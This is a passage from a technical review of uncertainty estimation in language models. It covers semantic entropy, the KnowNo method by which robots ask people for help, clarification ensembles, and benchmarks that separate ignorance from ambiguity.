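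The example is adapted from *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), where one bowl is plastic and the other metal. A model that has learned that metal is unsafe in a microwave should choose the plastic bowl, so if it gives both bowls the same probability, some of its uncertainty is epistemic.

### Three reasons for different answers

A language model can give different answers to the same question. Researchers group the answers that mean the same thing, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", and calculate the entropy of the groups, which they call semantic entropy. Semantic entropy can be high for three different reasons.

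| Question | Why the answers differ | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| What is the lowest number on the FM dial? | The request is ambiguous, because the answer depends on the country | Ask the user which country |
| What is one essential component of the fire triangle? | Heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct | Give any of them |
| A clear question about the Royal Proclamation | The model doesn't know the answer | Look it up, or decline to answer |

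The questions about the radio dial and the Royal Proclamation come from *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), and the fire triangle example comes from *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025). Information is worth seeking only if it could improve the answer, so the user is the right person to ask about the country but probably not about the Proclamation. Ambiguous requests are common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a study that found ambiguities in 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries.

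### Asking until one option remains

Ren and colleagues describe their method, KnowNo, as the first use of conformal prediction for planning with language models. It works as follows at each step of a task.

1. A language model proposes four possible actions, A to D, and the program adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the program records its probability for each letter. Probabilities of whole sentences would be a poor guide, because they depend heavily on length.
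3. Each option's score is one minus its probability, so a higher score means a worse fit. The threshold comes from 400 scenarios in which the right option is known.
4. If exactly one option is within the threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person, who chooses from the remaining options or stops the robot.

Suppose the threshold is 0.70, and the model gives the left bowl a probability of 0.48 and the right bowl 0.44. Both bowls stay in the prediction set, so the robot asks for help.

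If the person always answers correctly, the plan can fail only when the right option is missing from the set. Coverage of 85% therefore guarantees that at least 85% of plans succeed. But this rate is an average over all plans, so the plans the robot carries out without help can fail more than 15% of the time, as can the single-label answers of a system that abstains.

A robot keeps using the same calibration set, so Ren and colleagues also guard against an unrepresentative one. They calibrate to a success rate above the target so that the robot reaches the target for 99% of possible calibration sets. With 400 scenarios and a target of 85%, they calibrate at about 89%.

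In a task with several steps, each action affects what the robot sees next, so the steps are not exchangeable. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole tasks. It scores each task by the lowest probability that the model gives to a correct option at any step. If the correct options get 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the task's score is 0.5. Any cutoff low enough to include 0.5 also includes the other two, so the guarantee covers the whole plan.

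Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted food by a simulated user's preferences, with a target of 75%, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. They compared it with Simple Set, which adds options in order of probability until their total probability reaches a chosen level. They tuned that level so that both methods would produce the same number of correct plans.

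| Task and method | Correct plans | Tasks in which the robot asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 76% | 92% |
| Sorting food, Simple Set | 76% | 100% |
| Sorting food, no help | 41% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 0% |

KnowNo needed less help than Simple Set, but it still asked for help in most tasks. The robot completed only about three-quarters of the kitchen tasks. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only the plan and assumes that the robot perceives the objects correctly and can carry out the actions.

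### Why more than one option remains

The size of KnowNo's prediction set doesn't show why the robot needs help. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 in the kitchen scenarios, the plans still met the 85% success target, but the share of scenarios that required help rose from 67% to 86%. GPT-3.5 was biased toward the answer options labeled D and E. The instructions were no more ambiguous than before, so the extra requests for help were due to a weakness in the model.

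A robot may also ask when any of the options would do. In another example from Ren and colleagues, a user wants a soda, and either Coke or Sprite is acceptable. They adjust the calibration so that the prediction set has to contain at least one acceptable option. But if the model gives each drink a probability of 0.45 and the threshold is 0.70, both drinks stay in the set, and the robot asks an unnecessary question.

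Hou and colleagues offer a way to distinguish some of these cases. Their method generates several clarified versions of a request, gives each one to the same language model and combines the answers. The entropy of the combined answers then splits in two:

total = average entropy after clarification + mutual information between answer and clarification.

This is the same identity as for an ensemble, except that clarified inputs replace the different models and the epistemic and aleatoric labels are swapped. The mutual information is now the aleatoric part, because it measures how much the answer depends on what the user meant. The entropy that remains after clarification is the epistemic part.

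If the clarifications of the radio question name two countries, and the model gives a different answer for each with complete certainty, the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it due to ambiguity. If the model is split evenly between two answers about the Royal Proclamation however the question is worded, the whole bit counts as epistemic. A robot could use the same test by adding "the left one" or "the right one" to its instruction. If each addition leaves a single option, it is worth asking the user.

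The method fails for the fire triangle. No clarification narrows the three correct answers to one, so the method assigns 1.58 bits of epistemic uncertainty to a model that gives each of them equally often, even though all its answers are correct. The method makes the opposite error, mistaking missing knowledge for ambiguity, when a model has learned nothing about the Proclamation but confidently gives a different date for each wording.

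*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) tries to prevent this second error by measuring the spread of the clarifications, without using the model's answers. In tests on written questions, questions about images and database requests, this consistently reduced the correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates, although a low correlation is a poor guide to accuracy. The new estimate can also count an ambiguity that doesn't affect the answer, such as a choice between two countries that use the same radio band. It still relies on good clarifications, and Hou and colleagues got better results when they replaced the generated ones with clarifications from the data sets.

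### Testing how firmly the model holds an answer

Yadkori and colleagues (2024) proposed iterative prompting, which can be used even when a question has several right answers. They put one of the model's answers into the prompt and ask the question again. If the model's uncertainty is purely aleatoric, this should not change the probabilities of its answers. If some of it is epistemic, the probability of the repeated answer should rise, as the probability of heads does after the coin of unknown bias lands heads once.

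This works only if the model uses the answer in the prompt as evidence, as the forecaster uses a toss. Tomov and colleagues consider such assumptions unrealistic, citing research on conflicts between a model's knowledge and its prompt. A model that tends to copy its prompt would appear to lack knowledge it has.

Grünefeld and colleagues avoid repeated sampling. They approximate the epistemic variance of a predicted probability p by

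gᵀΣg,

where the gradient g records how much p changes when each parameter changes slightly, and Σ is the posterior covariance of the parameters. Estimating Σ requires training data, which are usually unavailable for large language models, so they replace it with the identity matrix. This leaves the squared length of g as the epistemic estimate, and the aleatoric estimate is p(1 − p). Their method ran 46 to 107 times faster than the methods they compared it with.

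But Σ is also the part of the formula that shrinks as data accumulate. Suppose a model of a coin has one parameter θ, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The squared gradient is then p²(1 − p)². At p = 1/2 this is 1/16, both before any tosses and after a million tosses that split evenly. In a large network the gradient also varies with the input, so it may still rank questions usefully. But the two estimates have no common scale, and Grünefeld and colleagues warn that the ratio between them is not meaningful. The ratio therefore can't show whether ignorance or ambiguity is the main problem.

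Grünefeld and colleagues tested how well the estimates predicted whether four language models had answered correctly. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the epistemic estimate had an AUROC of 0.55, and combining it with the aleatoric estimate gave 0.63, the best result on that dataset. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the epistemic estimate had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, while asking a model whether its own answer was right gave 0.69. They conclude that epistemic uncertainty may be less useful for detecting false statements than researchers had assumed.

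### Questions with known answer distributions

A test of correct against incorrect answers can't show whether an estimate separates ignorance from ambiguity. Tomov and colleagues therefore built two sets of questions with a known probability for each right answer. If p* is the true distribution of answers and p is the model's, they split the expected log loss into

H(p*) + KL(p*‖p).

The entropy of p* is the aleatoric part, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the epistemic part.

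When a question has only one right answer, the epistemic uncertainty is −log p(right answer), and entropy is a good guide to it. A model that divides its probability evenly between two answers gives the right one a probability of at most 1/2, so its epistemic uncertainty is at least 1 bit. A model with low entropy can still be wrong, but such mistakes must be rare if its average loss is low. This explains why existing methods do well on questions with one answer.

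Entropy is no longer a reliable guide to epistemic uncertainty when a question has several right answers. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", the true distribution is 67% Elsa and 33% Anna. A model that matches this distribution has an entropy of 0.91 bits and no epistemic uncertainty. A model that gives Elsa 99% has an entropy of only 0.08 bits but an epistemic uncertainty of 1.29 bits.

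Tomov and colleagues prove that no calculation based on p alone can solve this problem. The true distribution may equal p, in which case the epistemic part is zero. Or the only right answer may be the one with the lowest probability under p. With K possible answers, that probability is at most 1/K, so the epistemic part is then at least log K.

Tomov and colleagues extend the argument to ensembles. If each model is certain of a different answer, the mutual information is at its maximum, but the averaged forecast is exactly right if all the answers are equally common. This objection is weaker, because the forecast is then right by luck, like a forecast of 1/2 for an untossed coin that happens to be fair. Mutual information can at best predict the divergence on average, but it should still rank questions better than chance, which Tomov and colleagues could test.

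Their data sets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, contain 468 and 2,553 questions. They estimated the true distributions by counting how often each correct answer appears with the question's keywords in English Wikipedia, and used a language model to check that the passages state the fact. The counts for the fire triangle were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. Counts from two other large text collections gave similar distributions.

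The next table shows how often a question with higher epistemic uncertainty also received a higher estimate, where 0.5 is chance. The ranges cover the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B. The mutual information comes from ensembles of these three architectures.

| Estimate | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
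| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Small network reading the model's internal state | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Every method did much worse when questions had several right answers. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the estimates ranked epistemic uncertainty in the wrong order, as entropy does in the Frozen example. The earlier *MAQA* (2024) also found that questions with several right answers hurt uncertainty estimates more than ambiguously worded questions did.

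The mutual information comes from only three models, so it is a weak test of ensembles in general. The models are also small and date from 2024 and 2025. Larger ones may score differently, but the proof about p applies to models of any size.

More fundamentally, p* may not be the right target. A model that always answers "oxygen" to the fire triangle question is never wrong, which is enough for a user who wants one correct component. But by this measure its epistemic uncertainty is infinite, because it gives heat and fuel a probability of zero. The measure makes more sense when the proportions matter, as in a forecast. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach the Wikipedia frequencies with unlimited data.

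They suggest training models to represent their uncertainty, for example by predicting pairs of answers, an approach that higher-order calibration extends. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that extracting uncertainty after training has another limit, because most current methods measure only whether a model's answers agree with each other and so miss a false answer that the model gives every time.

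### Agents that can gather information

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the aleatoric–epistemic split loses its meaning once a model can ask questions. Adding a column to a table of data changes the kind of input, whereas a reply in a conversation only lengthens a string of text. Under the definition by true probability, the text before the reply and the text after it are still different inputs, as in the earlier chatbot case. But that definition doesn't determine what an agent should ask, which is the practical problem behind the objection. Kirchhof and colleagues propose three lines of research on this problem.

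- **Underspecification.** An agent may not know which task the user has in mind, or may lack details of it. Its prediction is then an average over possible tasks t, ∫ p(y | t) p(t | x) dt. A better-trained model would still face this uncertainty, because the missing information is the user's.
- **Interactive learning.** An agent has to choose questions that the user can answer and stop before the user loses patience. If it never asks, it must guess the missing details or give a long answer that covers every case.
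- **Richer output.** An agent can say which answers are possible, why it can't decide between them and what would settle the matter. Kirchhof and colleagues compare this to a conformal set expressed in words.

They accept that numbers are better when another program has to act on the result, and that the traditional split is still useful for choosing training data.

*Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested simple uncertainty scores on customer service agents that talk to a simulated user and can consult a database. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5, the AUROC for predicting failed tasks ranged from 0.47 to 0.69. The highest value came from asking GPT-4.1 to state its confidence on telecom tasks. Kimi-K2.5 completed 96.5% of its telecom tasks, so its AUROC values there are based on few failures.

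These scores averaged the uncertainty of the agent's actions over the whole conversation. An agent that starts out unsure of a traveler's dates and asks about them should become less uncertain, but the average still includes its early uncertainty. In the telecom tasks, uncertainty even fell more sharply late in the failed conversations than in the successful ones. Oh and colleagues recommend modeling how much each action reduces uncertainty. They note that a high score at one step still can't be used to tell whether the agent lacks knowledge or has several good actions to choose from.

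Better scores would also have to work with the models companies use. Most of the strongest models don't consistently provide their output probabilities, which KnowNo needs, and sampling many answers at every step of a long task is too expensive. Asking the model to state its confidence avoids both problems, but Oh and colleagues point out that this method has no theoretical basis and becomes less reliable as the conversation grows. Progress is also hard to measure, because only four of the 44 agent benchmarks they surveyed evaluate every turn.
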